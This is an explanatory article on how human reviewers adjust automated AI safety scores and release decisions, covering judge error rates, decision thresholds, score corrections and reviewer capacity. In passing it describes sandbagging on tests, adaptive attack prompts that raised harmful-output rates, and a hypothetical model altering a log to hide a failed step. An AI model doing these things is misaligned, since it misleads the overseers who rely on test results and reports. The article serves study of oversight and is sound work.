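# Human adjustment of automated safety scores in AI deployment decisions

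## What automated safety scores are and where people change them

An automated safety score is a number that software computes, without a person judging each case, to indicate how dangerous an AI model is. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, compute many such scores before they release a new model. Some scores measure behaviour, such as how often the model helps with a request it should refuse. Others measure capability, such as how much of a cyberattack the model can carry out when a tester instructs it to. People who review the results may change a label because they think the software mislabelled a transcript, change a score because they think the test exaggerated the danger, or override the decision a score implies because they think the model should be released anyway. Each of these changes is an adjustment.

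It is unclear whether adjustments lead to better release decisions. The people who make them often know things about a test that aren't reflected in the score, but they also work to deadlines, for employers who earn money from releases. For the behaviours that matter most, nobody knows the true rate of dangerous behaviour, which is probably very low, so the scores before and after adjustment can't be checked against it.

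### How a score is made

AILuminate is a safety benchmark from the nonprofit MLCommons. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0, which covers 12 categories of hazard, from violent crime and weapons of mass destruction to defamation and unqualified medical advice. The official test has 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each category, which MLCommons keeps confidential so that developers cannot tune a model to them. Contractors wrote the prompts to imitate both naive users, who ask outright for something harmful, and knowledgeable users, who add misleading context, such as a claim to be a safety researcher. The model under test answers each prompt once, with no follow-up.

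An automated judge, meaning a language model or classifier that labels another model's outputs, then marks every answer as violating or not violating a written standard. AILuminate's judge is an ensemble of language models, and a fixed rule combines their labels. MLCommons also keeps the ensemble secret, because a developer who had it could filter a model's answers through it and earn a perfect score for an imperfect system. People are already involved at this stage, because two companies supplied human labels for training the judge. Three raters labeled each answer, and the majority vote decided the label.

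Each model in the ensemble gives a probability that an answer is safe and a probability that it is unsafe. MLCommons computes the entropy of these probabilities, H = −Σ p log p, which is zero when the model is certain and largest when it is split evenly. Adjusting a threshold on the entropy makes the judge more or less conservative. In choosing the combining rule, MLCommons prioritized repeatable results and a low false-safe rate, the share of violating answers that the judge passes as non-violating.

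The score S is the percentage of answers that the judge marks as violating. For most grades, MLCommons divides S by a reference score to get a ratio, S*. The reference score is the worse of the scores of the two best-scoring models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights. A ratio of 3 or more is graded Poor, 1.5 up to 3 is Fair, between 0.5 and 1.5 is Good, and 0.5 or below is Very Good. Only the top grade, Excellent, has an absolute threshold of at most 0.1% violating answers, or 12 in 12,000, which systems at the time could not meet.

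MLCommons offers a single overall grade to help nontechnical users answer yes-or-no questions, the first of which is "Should I release this system?" Users still have to set the release threshold by choosing the minimum grade that counts as a yes. The relative scale makes this choice harder. A model graded Good produces about as many violations as a well-behaved small open model, so it is ordinary by comparison, but its violations may still be intolerable. The grade can also change when the model hasn't, because the reference changes. Ghosh and colleagues add that they built their hazard categories to sort content, not to assess the risk of actual harm.

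Developers attach a different sort of threshold to capability tests. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy on models that could contribute to severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The policy has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI runs automated tests on every model the policy covers. For each test, it sets in advance an "indicative threshold", a level of performance that suggests the model may have reached High or Critical. Crossing a threshold starts a discussion among people but does not by itself hold back the model.

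Some teams outside safety testing have gone further and refused to set a threshold until people have checked the automated judge. Kolli, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents*, tested AI agents that answer business questions from a company's data. They used the automated scores to compare versions and find faults, but argue that experts should grade a sample of the same runs before any automated verdict can block a release.

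### How a judge goes wrong

Suppose that a model gives 10,000 answers and that 50 of them truly violate the standard. With invented but plausible error rates, the judge might sort them like this:

| | Truly violating | Truly harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge flags the answer** | 45 | 199 |
| **Judge leaves it unflagged** | 5 | 9,751 |

The base rate is how often the dangerous behaviour occurs in the cases that matter, here 50 in 10,000, or 0.5%. Sensitivity is the share of truly violating answers that the judge flags, here 45 of 50, or 90%. The false-safe rate is the share of those answers that it misses, here 10%. Specificity is the share of truly harmless answers that the judge does not flag, here 9,751 of 9,950, or 98%.

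The score is badly wrong even though those figures are respectable. The judge flagged 244 answers, so the score is 2.44%, almost five times the true rate, and fewer than one flag in five is correct. Harmless answers outnumber violating ones by about 200 to 1, so even a small error rate on harmless answers produces more flags than the real violations do.

AILuminate's judge is designed to err in this direction. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that keeping its false-safe rate low left it with a high rate of false alarms, and that the resulting uncertainty can span several grades. They argue that the relative scale largely corrects for this, because the same judge also overstates the reference system's score. When violations are rare, it corrects only partly. If the reference system truly violates the standard 1% of the time, the judge in the example flags 288 of its 10,000 answers. The model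 under test truly violates it half as often and should get a Very Good, but its measured ratio is 244/288, or 0.85, so it gets a Good. False alarms make up most of both scores, which makes the two systems look more alike than they are. Statistical formulas can work back from the measured 2.44% to the true 0.5% if someone has measured the judge's error rates well.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a calibrated judge gives each of a thousand answers a 10% chance of being unsafe, about a hundred of them should be unsafe. Anchoring is the tendency to make judgments close to a number one has already seen. A reviewer who knows that a model scored 2.44% before she opens the transcripts will tend to give an estimate near 2.44%, even if she would have given a quite different one without seeing the score.

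### Why nobody knows the true rate

The table included the true column, but no one has it in practice, first because some behaviours are rare. A behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 answers has an 89% chance of not appearing in a test of 12,000 prompts, yet it would occur about a hundred times in ten million answers to the public. MLCommons checked its own benchmark with a questionnaire that lists, among the ways a benchmark can fail, having too few prompts to catch rare critical events.

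Tests also differ from real use. AILuminate has no long conversations, no prompts recorded from real users and no expert attackers. When PRISM Eval, a testing company that worked with MLCommons on an exploratory study, let software revise its prompts in response to a model's answers, the prompts' success rate at drawing out harmful behaviour rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. A rate measured on fixed prompts therefore does not translate simply into the rate under determined attack.

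The model itself may also cause errors in the score. OpenAI defines sandbagging as a model's ability and tendency to respond to a safety or capability test significantly differently from how it performs in real conditions. If a model can recognise a test, a low score may reflect only how it behaves in tests, and a larger test of the same kind does not correct this.

A developer that withholds a model never observes it in public use, so the developer cannot learn what harm, if any, the model would have done. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels.

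### Three places to change a score

The smallest adjustment is to relabel one transcript. AILuminate's written standard permits a story in which one bank robber urges on another, but it doesn't permit the model to encourage a robbery in its own voice. If the judge flags such a story, a reviewer who knows the rule changes the label to harmless. Reviewers can also change a label from harmless to harmful. MLCommons brought in psychiatric specialists at Stanford's Brainstorm lab to find unacceptable answers about suicide and self-harm that an ordinary annotator might miss. One changed label moves an AILuminate score by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, so relabelling affects a decision only when reviewers change many labels or when a single transcript is alarming in itself.

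The errors a reviewer can find depend on how much of the record they see. Kolli and colleagues examined a set of 30 finance runs in which every final answer looked complete and plausible. The logs showed that the agent had used the wrong source table in 15 runs and skipped a required analysis in 27.

People can also correct the score as a whole, without rechecking every label. A team might compare a few hundred of the judge's labels with human ones, conclude that the judge raises too many false alarms, and report 0.5% instead of 2.44%. A team might also raise the figure. When a model appears to be sandbagging, one of the two responses in OpenAI's framework is to assume a conservative upper bound on what the model could do if it tried. OpenAI also treats the result of any single round of capability testing as a lower bound, since users may later find better ways to draw out the model's abilities.

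An override leaves the score unchanged but reverses the decision it implied. For example, a model might score just above the indicative threshold for High cyber capability, but experts decide that the test rewarded memorised solutions, and the company releases the model without the safeguards that High would require. Or a model might score below every threshold, but the company holds it back because testers saw something in the transcripts that no test measured. OpenAI's framework allows both, because its determinations reflect "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence" as well as test results. If another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, the framework also lets OpenAI lower its own requirements without changing the score or the finding. OpenAI may do this provided it says so publicly, does not meaningfully raise the overall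 risk and remains more protective than the other developer.

### Towards caution or towards release

The direction of an adjustment matters as much as its size. A judge tuned to miss very few violations produces many false alarms, so staff who review its flags will mostly be removing them, and each removal lowers the score. If they review nothing else, the score can only fall. In the example above, a perfect reviewer who read all 244 flagged answers would bring the count down to 45, below the true 50, because the judge didn't flag the other 5 violations. This error is called verification bias. AILuminate's guidance for annotators is to assume benign intent when a prompt or answer is ambiguous, which also tends to lower the score.

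A company that wrongly adjusts a score towards release may find out when someone gets hurt, but if it wrongly adjusts towards caution, it gets no evidence of the mistake, even though it loses time, revenue and whatever good the model would have done. This makes cautious adjustments harder to evaluate, although it does not make them worse.

People can take precautions before a model's risk classification is final. In August 2026, OpenAI paused work on Astra, a model then in development, wherever that work did not meet stricter security rules. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had not yet made a final classification, but preliminary tests had left it unable to rule out the Critical level. By 1 September, OpenAI had more evidence and concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the Critical threshold.

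### Who decides

At OpenAI, people can depart from what an automated score implied at no fewer than three points: when the Safety Advisory Group interprets the results, when OpenAI's leadership decides on the group's recommendation, and when a board committee exercises oversight. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), posted on 18 November, describes three stages: research in sealed-off computing environments, internal deployment to OpenAI's employees, and external deployment. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. The determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, which consists of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, but this wording leaves it unclear which determinations reach the group. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may also oversee the determinations. Under the 2025 framework, the advisory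 group receives a report of the automated test results, can ask for deeper investigation, and makes a recommendation that leadership may approve or reject. The board committee can postpone a release until the model meets safety criteria, according to the Dutch technology site Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*. Some of this may change, since Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026.

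Outsiders have begun to see a little of this process. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four safety and research organisations would work as "embedded assessors" of how it evaluates and manages risk. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time. The restriction on messages matters for studying adjustments because the reasons for changing a score may appear in colleagues' conversations but not in the published results.

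## When a human adjustment should improve a release decision

An adjustment affects a release decision only if it moves the estimated risk across the release threshold. A reviewer who corrects an estimate from 1% to 0.5% changes nothing if the developer would have released the model at either figure. Whether adjustments help therefore depends on where the threshold should be. In decision theory, that depends on how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be.

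### The risk at which to hold a model back

Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, meaning that its release would cause serious harm. Holding back a safe model costs H, mostly in lost revenue and lost usefulness, and releasing a dangerous one costs R. The expected cost of a hold is (1 − p) × H and the expected cost of a release is p × R, so a hold is cheaper whenever

p > H / (H + R).

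If a harmful release does 50 times as much damage as a needless hold, the developer should hold back any model whose probability of being harmful is above 1/51, or about 2%. That includes a model it believes is 97% likely to be safe. Elkan derives the general rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) and gives the comparable case of a bank refusing a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate.

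The ratio of 50 is only an illustration. At a ratio of 10 the threshold is 9%, and at 1,000 it is 0.1%. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a study of when to offer donated kidneys outside the usual order, uses the same formula and reports results at seven cost ratios, from 0.1 to 9, chosen beforehand. A release team could do the same. If the decision is the same at every ratio anyone finds plausible, the team doesn't need to agree on an exact figure.

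The costs themselves are easy to get wrong. Elkan's example is a well-known dataset of German loan applicants, whose cost table assigns 0 to refusing a bad borrower, 1 to refusing a good one and 5 to lending to a bad one. But a bank that refuses a loan has the same cash afterwards whoever the applicant was, so the two costs of refusal should be equal. Similarly, a developer earns nothing from a held model, whether it is dangerous or safe. R should therefore be the extra cost of releasing a dangerous model compared with holding it. If a harmful release costs 50 in total and every hold costs 1, R is 49, and the correction raises the threshold only from 1.96% to 2%. If a harmful release costs 5, the correction raises the threshold from 17% to 20%.

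The threshold also depends on what the cautious option is. If stronger safeguards would prevent the harm entirely and cost a fifth as much as a needless hold, the developer should add them at any risk above 0.2/50.2, or about 0.4%.

None of these percentages is a test score. Someone has to judge from the score how likely a model is to be dangerous, because a model that gives violating answers to 2.44% of prompts does not have a 2.44% chance of being dangerous.

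### Break-even rates for overrides

How often an override has to be right also depends on how much worse a harmful release is than a needless hold. Suppose it is 50 times as bad, and reviewers switch 51 models from release to hold, only one of which was dangerous. Preventing that one harmful release offsets the 50 needless holds, so the reviewers break even although 98% of their overrides were mistaken.

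Overrides from hold to release must be right much more often than overrides from release to hold. If one harmful release is as bad as 50 unnecessary holds, and reviewers release 51 models that the scores would have held back, a single dangerous model among them offsets the benefit of releasing the other 50. At least 98% of the models they release must therefore be safe. A developer would need about 150 such releases in a row without a harmful one to be 95% confident of meeting that standard, and only if any harm would have been detected.

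An override towards release therefore needs a much better reviewer than an override towards a hold. This difference comes from assuming that a harmful release is worse than a needless hold, and it would disappear if the two were equally bad.

### How far a finding should move the estimate

The standard way to combine a score with a reviewer's finding is to work in odds, where a 1% risk is 1 to 99. The reviewer estimates how much more likely the finding would be if the model were dangerous than if it were safe. Multiplying the old odds by this number, called the likelihood ratio, gives the new odds.

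Suppose the score implies a 1% risk, so the developer would release the model. A reviewer reads the transcripts and finds that the model altered a log to hide a failed step. She thinks a dangerous model is five times as likely to do this as a safe one. That raises the odds from 1:99 to 5:99, a risk of 4.8%, and the developer should hold the model back.

But suppose the automated judge had already flagged the altered log, and the flag had helped raise the risk implied by the score to 1%. The reviewer should then compare dangerous and safe models *that have the same score*. Among those, an altered log might be only 1.5 times as likely to come from a dangerous model as from a safe one. The odds become 1.5 to 99, the risk is 1.5%, and the developer should release the model. The reviewer was right about the transcript, but she reversed the decision by counting the altered log twice. With these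 numbers, any likelihood ratio above 1.98 leads to a hold, so even modest double counting can change the decision.

Odds also help with the judge's own probabilities. Elkan shows how to correct them when the base rate changes. Suppose half the answers in a judge's training data were violating, and the judge gives a new answer a 90% probability of violating the standard, which is odds of 9 to 1. In a population where only 0.5% of answers violate the standard, the same evidence gives a probability of 4.3%. The correction assumes that violating answers resemble the violating ones in the training data and that harmless answers resemble the harmless ones, which may not hold for new kinds of attack.

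### When a second opinion is not independent

Double counting matters most when danger is rare, because an independent second warning is then so informative. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. A disease affects 0.1% of patients, and the doctor and the AI system each detect 70% of cases and raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy people. After one flag, the chance of disease is 6.5%. Two independent flags raise it to 83.1%. If the second flag only repeats the first, the chance is still 6.5%, and a doctor who takes the agreement as confirmation will greatly overestimate it.

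Between these extremes, Amin and colleagues measure overlap as the share of the AI system's information that the person already has. They model each side as averaging a set of equally informative clues. Suppose a reviewer has ten clues and a score reflects four, three of which she already has, so the overlap is 75%. Together they have 11 distinct clues. If she has no other information and weights all 11 equally, her mean squared error is 9% lower than with her own ten alone. If she treats the score as wholly new information, she gives the three shared clues double weight, and her error is 2% higher than if she had ignored the score, even though it included a clue she didn't have.

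Amin and colleagues find that the effect depends on how much overlap there is and how accurate the AI system is. When there is little overlap, people benefit from the system even if they ignore the overlap. At intermediate levels, people do worse with a weak system and better with a strong one. When overlap is high, it is best to rely only on the person or only on the system, whichever is more accurate. Their model assumes that people know how accurate each source is and err only by treating the sources as independent. Real reviewers may also misjudge how accurate the sources are. According to *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), the radiologists studied by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues ignored the overlap and also gave AI predictions too little weight.

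Reviewers are more likely to improve a release decision when they see material that the score did not use, such as long conversations, attacks by experts or logs of the steps behind a finished answer. A reviewer who rereads transcripts that the automated judge has already labelled can correct its labels, but her general impression of the model adds less information than it appears to.

### Broken legs

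The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example of a fact that should override a formula. In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a table of past behaviour gives Professor Glotz a 90% chance of going to the movies on any Friday, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the table. In a release decision, a comparable fact might be that a software fault crashed half the tests and recorded each crash as a failure by the model. The low capability score would then be very weak evidence of what the model can do.

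Meehl nevertheless believed that formulas usually predict at least as well as experts. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reviews the evidence. In the 1920s, the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored Illinois prisoners on 21 yes-or-no factors and added up the points. When his method classed a man as unlikely to violate parole, it was right 86% of the time, compared with 85% and 80% for two prison psychiatrists, who could also answer "uncertain". When it classed a man as a likely violator, it was right 51% of the time, compared with 30% and 51% for the psychiatrists. A 2000 meta-analysis by Grove and colleagues covered 136 predictions. Formulas were clearly better than people in 46%, about equal in 48%, and clearly worse in fewer than 6%.

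Recht argues that this result is almost true by definition. Suppose that 30% of the cases with identical recorded data turn out badly. If predictions are scored by average accuracy, the best forecast for every case in the group depends only on that 30%, and a formula can compute it. An expert who looks at the same data and treats the cases differently can only do worse, as long as the future resembles the past. To do better, the expert needs a fact outside the data, and Meehl answered that even then someone should count how often the expert's exceptions prove correct.

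The argument applies only partly to releases. Recht distinguishes mechanical rules, which can be any step-by-step procedure, from actuarial rules, which use the frequency of past outcomes. A safety benchmark with a release threshold is mechanical but not actuarial, because nobody has counted how many models with a given score went on to cause serious harm. There have been too few models, and they change too quickly, for such a count. Labelling transcripts is closer to Meehl's problem, since there are thousands of cases, two possible labels and a written standard. The parole studies are a fair warning against relabelling transcripts on instinct, but they don't show that a benchmark beats a release committee.

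In *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust replied to the broken-leg argument. They accepted that decisive exceptions exist but argued that experts find too many, so wrong exceptions outnumber right ones. Comparing those two numbers is a good test of an expert if both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, but the direction of the override matters more when one kind is worse.

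Suppose a developer's scores clear 1,000 models for release, but 10 of them are dangerous in a way that no test measured. A reviewer holds 9 of those 10, along with 50 safe models that she wrongly believes are dangerous. Most of her overrides are wrong, but she is still very useful if releasing a dangerous model is 50 times as harmful as needlessly holding a safe one. In that case, she prevents harm equivalent to 450 needless holds and causes 50.

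Suppose that the scores hold back 1,000 models, 100 of them dangerous. The reviewer releases 460 because she thinks the tests exaggerated their danger, and she is right about 450. Almost 98% of her overrides are correct, but if one harmful release is as bad as 50 needless holds, the 10 harmful releases outweigh the 450 holds she avoided. The objection that people see too many exceptions, or "broken legs", is therefore most serious when the supposed exception is a reason to release.

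One response is to ration overrides. *Budgeting Discretion* (2026), a theoretical and empirical study of officials who may depart from a default rule, considers an official who has one override and two decisions to make. The official should use the override on the first decision only if the gain is at least the average gain from saving it for the second. If the default is wrong one time in ten and correcting it gains 20 on average, that threshold is 2. Rationing makes more sense for overrides that release a model than for overrides that hold one back, because a developer with no holds left might have to release a model it knew to be dangerous.

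### How much weight a score deserves

A simple model of anchoring treats the final estimate as a mixture:

final estimate = w × score's estimate + (1 − w) × reviewer's own estimate.

The reviewer ignores the score when w is 0 and adopts it when w is 1. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, calls w the weight of advice and cites earlier research in which people moved, on average, about 30% of the way towards the advice.

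A large w is not in itself a bias. If the two estimates are right on average and their errors are independent, the reviewer should weight each in inverse proportion to its mean squared error. If the reviewer's errors are typically twice as large as the score's, the score should get a weight of 80%. With a risk of 2.4% implied by the score and 0.6% estimated by the reviewer, the best combined estimate is then 2.04%, just above the 2% threshold, so the developer should hold the model back. A reviewer who gave the score only the usual 30% would arrive at 1.14% and release the model.

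If the score's errors are twice as large as the reviewer's, the score should get a weight of 20%, which gives a combined estimate of 0.96%. Anchoring heavily on the score then leads to a needless hold. Sandbagging is a worse problem because repeated runs of the test may agree closely, which makes a misleading score look precise and seem to deserve a heavy weight. When a reviewer finds a "broken leg", a decisive fact that the score doesn't reflect, the score's weight should be close to zero, whatever it was for the previous model.

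Anchoring can also cause double counting. Suppose a committee gives equal weight to the score and a reviewer's estimate, but the reviewer saw the score first and moved her estimate halfway towards it. The score then has a weight of 75%, although the committee believes it is 50%. The committee can avoid this by asking for her estimate before she sees the score.

### Reviewers with limited capacity

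The discussion so far has assumed that the reviewer stays equally accurate however many cases she handles. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated what happens if she doesn't. In the simulation, AI agents run commands and edit files. A language model gives each proposed action a risk score. Actions above a chosen score go to a human reviewer, and the rest go ahead automatically. Turan used 125 actions, many of them deliberately difficult, and labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block.

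He first assumed a perfect reviewer. With a penalty of 1 for a false alarm and 50 for letting through an action that should be blocked, the policy with the lowest total penalty was to send almost everything to the reviewer. He then assumed that the reviewer makes no mistakes until she reaches her capacity, a set number of reviews. After that, her chance of catching a dangerous action falls by 2 percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 50 reviews, she reaches that minimum at the 90th.

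| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions that got through at that share | Dangerous actions that got through when she reviewed everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Reviewing about two-thirds of the actions was safer in every case than reviewing all of them. Turan points out that this follows directly from the assumed fatigue and is not a finding about real people. The labels are one person's judgments, and the 125 actions are not a representative sample. When he had a language model label the actions in the roles of three reviewers, the three sets of labels agreed only moderately.

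*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) assumes instead that the reviewer makes mistakes, but no more often when she is busy. The best policy is then to send her the cases where a review saves the most, after accounting for her time and likely errors, and to stop when the next review would save nothing. Under that policy, a larger review budget never makes the outcome worse. The case for reviewing less to improve safety therefore depends on whether, and how much, reviewers get worse as they get busier.

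For a release, the closest equivalent is transcript review, where one person may face hundreds of flagged answers. A tired reviewer of agents approves a dangerous action, but someone tired of reading transcripts may leave the judge's flags in place, which keeps the score too high. If most flags are false alarms, she may instead get into the habit of dismissing them, even correct ones, which makes the score too low.

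Developers can also postpone a release until their reviewers have caught up, an option that these models leave out. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) recommends that managers raise the threshold for human review as the backlog grows, so that reviewers keep up with the riskiest cases. That makes sense when managers can't control when cases arrive, but a developer chooses its own release date.

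## Correcting a score with human labels when dangerous behaviour is rare

When dangerous behaviour is rare and most of a judge's flags are false alarms, the obvious adjustment is to estimate the number of false alarms and subtract it. Suppose a developer has 100,000 transcripts from a model, of which 100, or 0.1%, are dangerous. A judge with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity flags 90 of the dangerous transcripts and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. The raw score is 1,089 in 100,000, or 1.089%, about eleven times the true rate.

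### Subtracting the false alarms

If r is the true rate, dangerous transcripts contribute sensitivity × r to the flagged share and harmless ones contribute (1 − specificity) × (1 − r):

flagged share = sensitivity × r + (1 − specificity) × (1 − r).

Solving for r gives

r = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the example, the formula gives (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00089 / 0.89 = 0.001, which is the true rate of 0.1%. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models that judge other models' answers. The paper uses it for the share of answers that are correct, but the algebra is the same for the share that are dangerous.

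The developer doesn't know the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and has to estimate them from a calibration sample, a set of cases that both people and the judge have labelled. Suppose the sample includes 500 harmless cases. The judge flags five of them on average, but a particular sample may easily contain three or seven. If the developer already knows that the sensitivity is 90%, the corrected rate depends on that count as follows:

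| False alarms among 500 harmless cases | Estimated specificity | Corrected danger rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.4% | 0.55% |
| 4 | 99.2% | 0.32% |
| 5 | 99.0% | 0.10% |
| 6 | 98.8% | Below zero, so 0% |

A difference of two or three labels can therefore determine whether a model is released. Suppose the developer will release the model only if fewer than 0.5% of its transcripts are dangerous. About a quarter of samples this size would contain three or fewer false alarms, in which case the developer would hold back a model that is well within the limit. A model with a true rate of 0.6% is over the limit, but 38% of samples would contain six or more false alarms, which would bring its corrected rate below 0.5%.

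### How wide the interval is

Lee and colleagues recommend reporting a confidence interval with the corrected rate. Its width depends on the standard error, whose square is approximately

[ f(1 − f)/n + (1 − r)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + r² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ] / (Se + Sp − 1)².

Here f is the flagged share of the n transcripts in the test set, Sp is specificity, Se is sensitivity, and the calibration sample has m₀ harmless and m₁ dangerous cases. The first term is error from the test set, since another 100,000 transcripts would have produced a slightly different number of flags. The other two terms are errors from the calibration sample.

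With 500 calibration cases of each kind, the test set contributes a standard error of 0.04 percentage points. Uncertainty about specificity contributes 0.50 points, five times the true rate, and uncertainty about sensitivity contributes less than 0.002 points. Judging a million transcripts instead of 100,000 would barely narrow the interval, because it would reduce only the 0.04-point error from the test set.

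Lee and colleagues calculate a 95% interval by going 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, after small adjustments for low counts. For example, they add one correct and one incorrect label to each calibration group, and cut the interval off at 0 and 100%. If the judge makes exactly the expected number of errors in the calibration sample, the interval runs from 0 to 0.94%, so anyone using the 0.5% limit would still not know whether to release the model.

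Specificity matters so much because an error in it shifts the estimated rate by almost the same amount whatever the true rate is, while an error in sensitivity changes the estimate only in proportion. If the judge catches 45% of dangerous transcripts and the developer believes it catches 90%, the corrected rate is about half the true rate. That error is serious, but a few extra false alarms can cause a much larger one.

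It follows that most calibration labels should go to harmless cases. Lee and colleagues give an approximate rule for judges with low error rates:

m₀ / m₁ ≈ (1/f − 1) × √((1 − Sp)/(1 − Se)).

In the example the ratio is about 29 to 1, so 1,000 labels would cover about 966 harmless cases and 34 dangerous ones. If the error rates are unknown, they suggest first labelling a small pilot sample, such as ten cases of each kind. The better split reduces the standard error from 0.50 to 0.36 percentage points, which is still more than three times the true rate. Reducing the part of the error due to specificity to 0.05 points, half the true rate, would take about 50,000 harmless cases.

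The method works much better when the measured outcome is not rare. In simulations with a poor judge, 1,000 test cases and 200 calibration cases, the corrected intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time, while intervals around the raw score almost always missed it. Lee and colleagues also estimated how often each of six chatbots won comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. The average intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, which may be tolerable for a win rate near 50% but is too wide to be useful for a danger rate of 0.1%.

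### Where the calibration cases come from

A thousand randomly chosen transcripts would contain only one dangerous case on average, so the developer has to find or write more for the calibration sample. That sample will then have a much higher share of dangerous cases than the test set. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen estimate still works despite this difference if the judge's rate of flagging dangerous cases is the same in both sets, and so is its rate of flagging harmless cases.

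Other corrections are unreliable when the calibration sample has a different share of dangerous cases from the data being scored. Prediction-powered inference, a common alternative, starts from the share of cases the judge flags and adds the average difference between human and judge labels in the calibration sample. Suppose half the calibration cases are dangerous. The judge misses a tenth of that half, which adds 5 percentage points, and raises false alarms on 1% of the other half, which subtracts 0.5. The correction therefore moves the estimate from 1.09% to 5.59%, further from the true rate. When the calibration sample and the scored data come from the same population, prediction-powered inference can have lower variance than the previous correction.

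The Rogan–Gladen assumption that the judge has the same error rates on the calibration sample and on real transcripts can also fail. If people write blatant examples of dangerous behaviour for the calibration sample, the judge will probably catch a larger share of them than of the dangerous behaviour in real transcripts. The developer will then overestimate the judge's sensitivity and underestimate how often dangerous behaviour occurs.

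It may be better to skip the judge and use the simplest alternative, in which people label a random sample and report the share that is dangerous. Lee and colleagues compare this method with the corrected score. Their condition implies that, for the judge in this example, the corrected score has the lower variance only if the true rate is above about 1.4%. At 0.1%, direct labelling is better. If people read 1,000 random transcripts and find one dangerous case, as expected at that rate, the exact 95% interval is roughly 0.003% to 0.56%. That is narrower than the corrected score's interval from 1,000 calibration labels and 100,000 judged transcripts.

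### Cases the judge did not flag

The judge is more useful for choosing which transcripts people read. If they read all 1,089 flagged transcripts and label them correctly, they find the 90 dangerous ones and remove all 999 false alarms. The developer no longer has to estimate specificity. The count of 90 is still too low, because the other 10 dangerous transcripts are among the 98,911 that the judge did not flag, so nobody read them. This error is called verification bias.

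The reviewers cannot tell from the flagged cases whether the undercount is 10%, which may seem harmless, or much larger. The judge caught every dangerous transcript they have seen, so its sensitivity appears to be 100%. If its true sensitivity were 30%, they would find 30 dangerous transcripts and report a rate of 0.03%, and its sensitivity would still appear to be 100%.

People have to read unflagged transcripts to find out what the judge misses. A random sample of 3,000 of the 98,911 contains 0.3 dangerous ones on average. About 73% of such samples contain none, which suggests that the judge missed nothing. About 23% contain exactly one, which suggests that the judge missed 33, since each sampled transcript represents 33 unflagged ones. Both estimates are far from the actual number, 10. People would have to read about 26,000 unflagged transcripts for a 95% chance of finding at least one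 of the 10.

A check that finds no dangerous cases still rules out high rates. If a fraction r of cases is dangerous, the chance of seeing none in n random cases is (1 − r)ⁿ, or approximately e^(−rn). This falls to 5% when rn is about 3, so after n cases with none dangerous, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n (the "rule of three"). For a test of 12,000 prompts with no dangerous answers, the limit is 0.025%. The previous section's figure of about 150 releases without harm comes from the same rule (3/0.02).

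For the 3,000 unflagged transcripts the limit is 0.1%, or about 99 dangerous transcripts among all the unflagged ones. Adding the 90 confirmed cases puts the total between 90 and 189, a rate of 0.09% to 0.19%. This takes 4,089 human labels. Labelling the same number of randomly chosen transcripts would turn up about four dangerous ones and give a 95% interval of roughly 0.03% to 0.25%.

With a few thousand labels, the best plan here is to read every flagged transcript and a random sample of the rest. The result is well below a limit of 0.5%, so the developer can release the model without knowing exactly how many cases the judge missed. If the limit were 0.15%, the same check wouldn't show whether the model met it. The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise dangerous transcripts, which becomes less likely when almost everything they read is harmless.

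### Reading a published table

*SARSteer* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to make models that take spoken input refuse harmful requests. The researchers used an automated judge to measure how often the models complied, and checked the judge's labels against human labels on 500 responses. The annotators did not know which model had produced a response, whether that model had the new defence, or how the judge had labelled the response.

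| | **Judge: safe** | **Judge: unsafe** |
|---|---|---|
| **Human: safe** | 271 | 43 |
| **Human: unsafe** | 3 | 183 |

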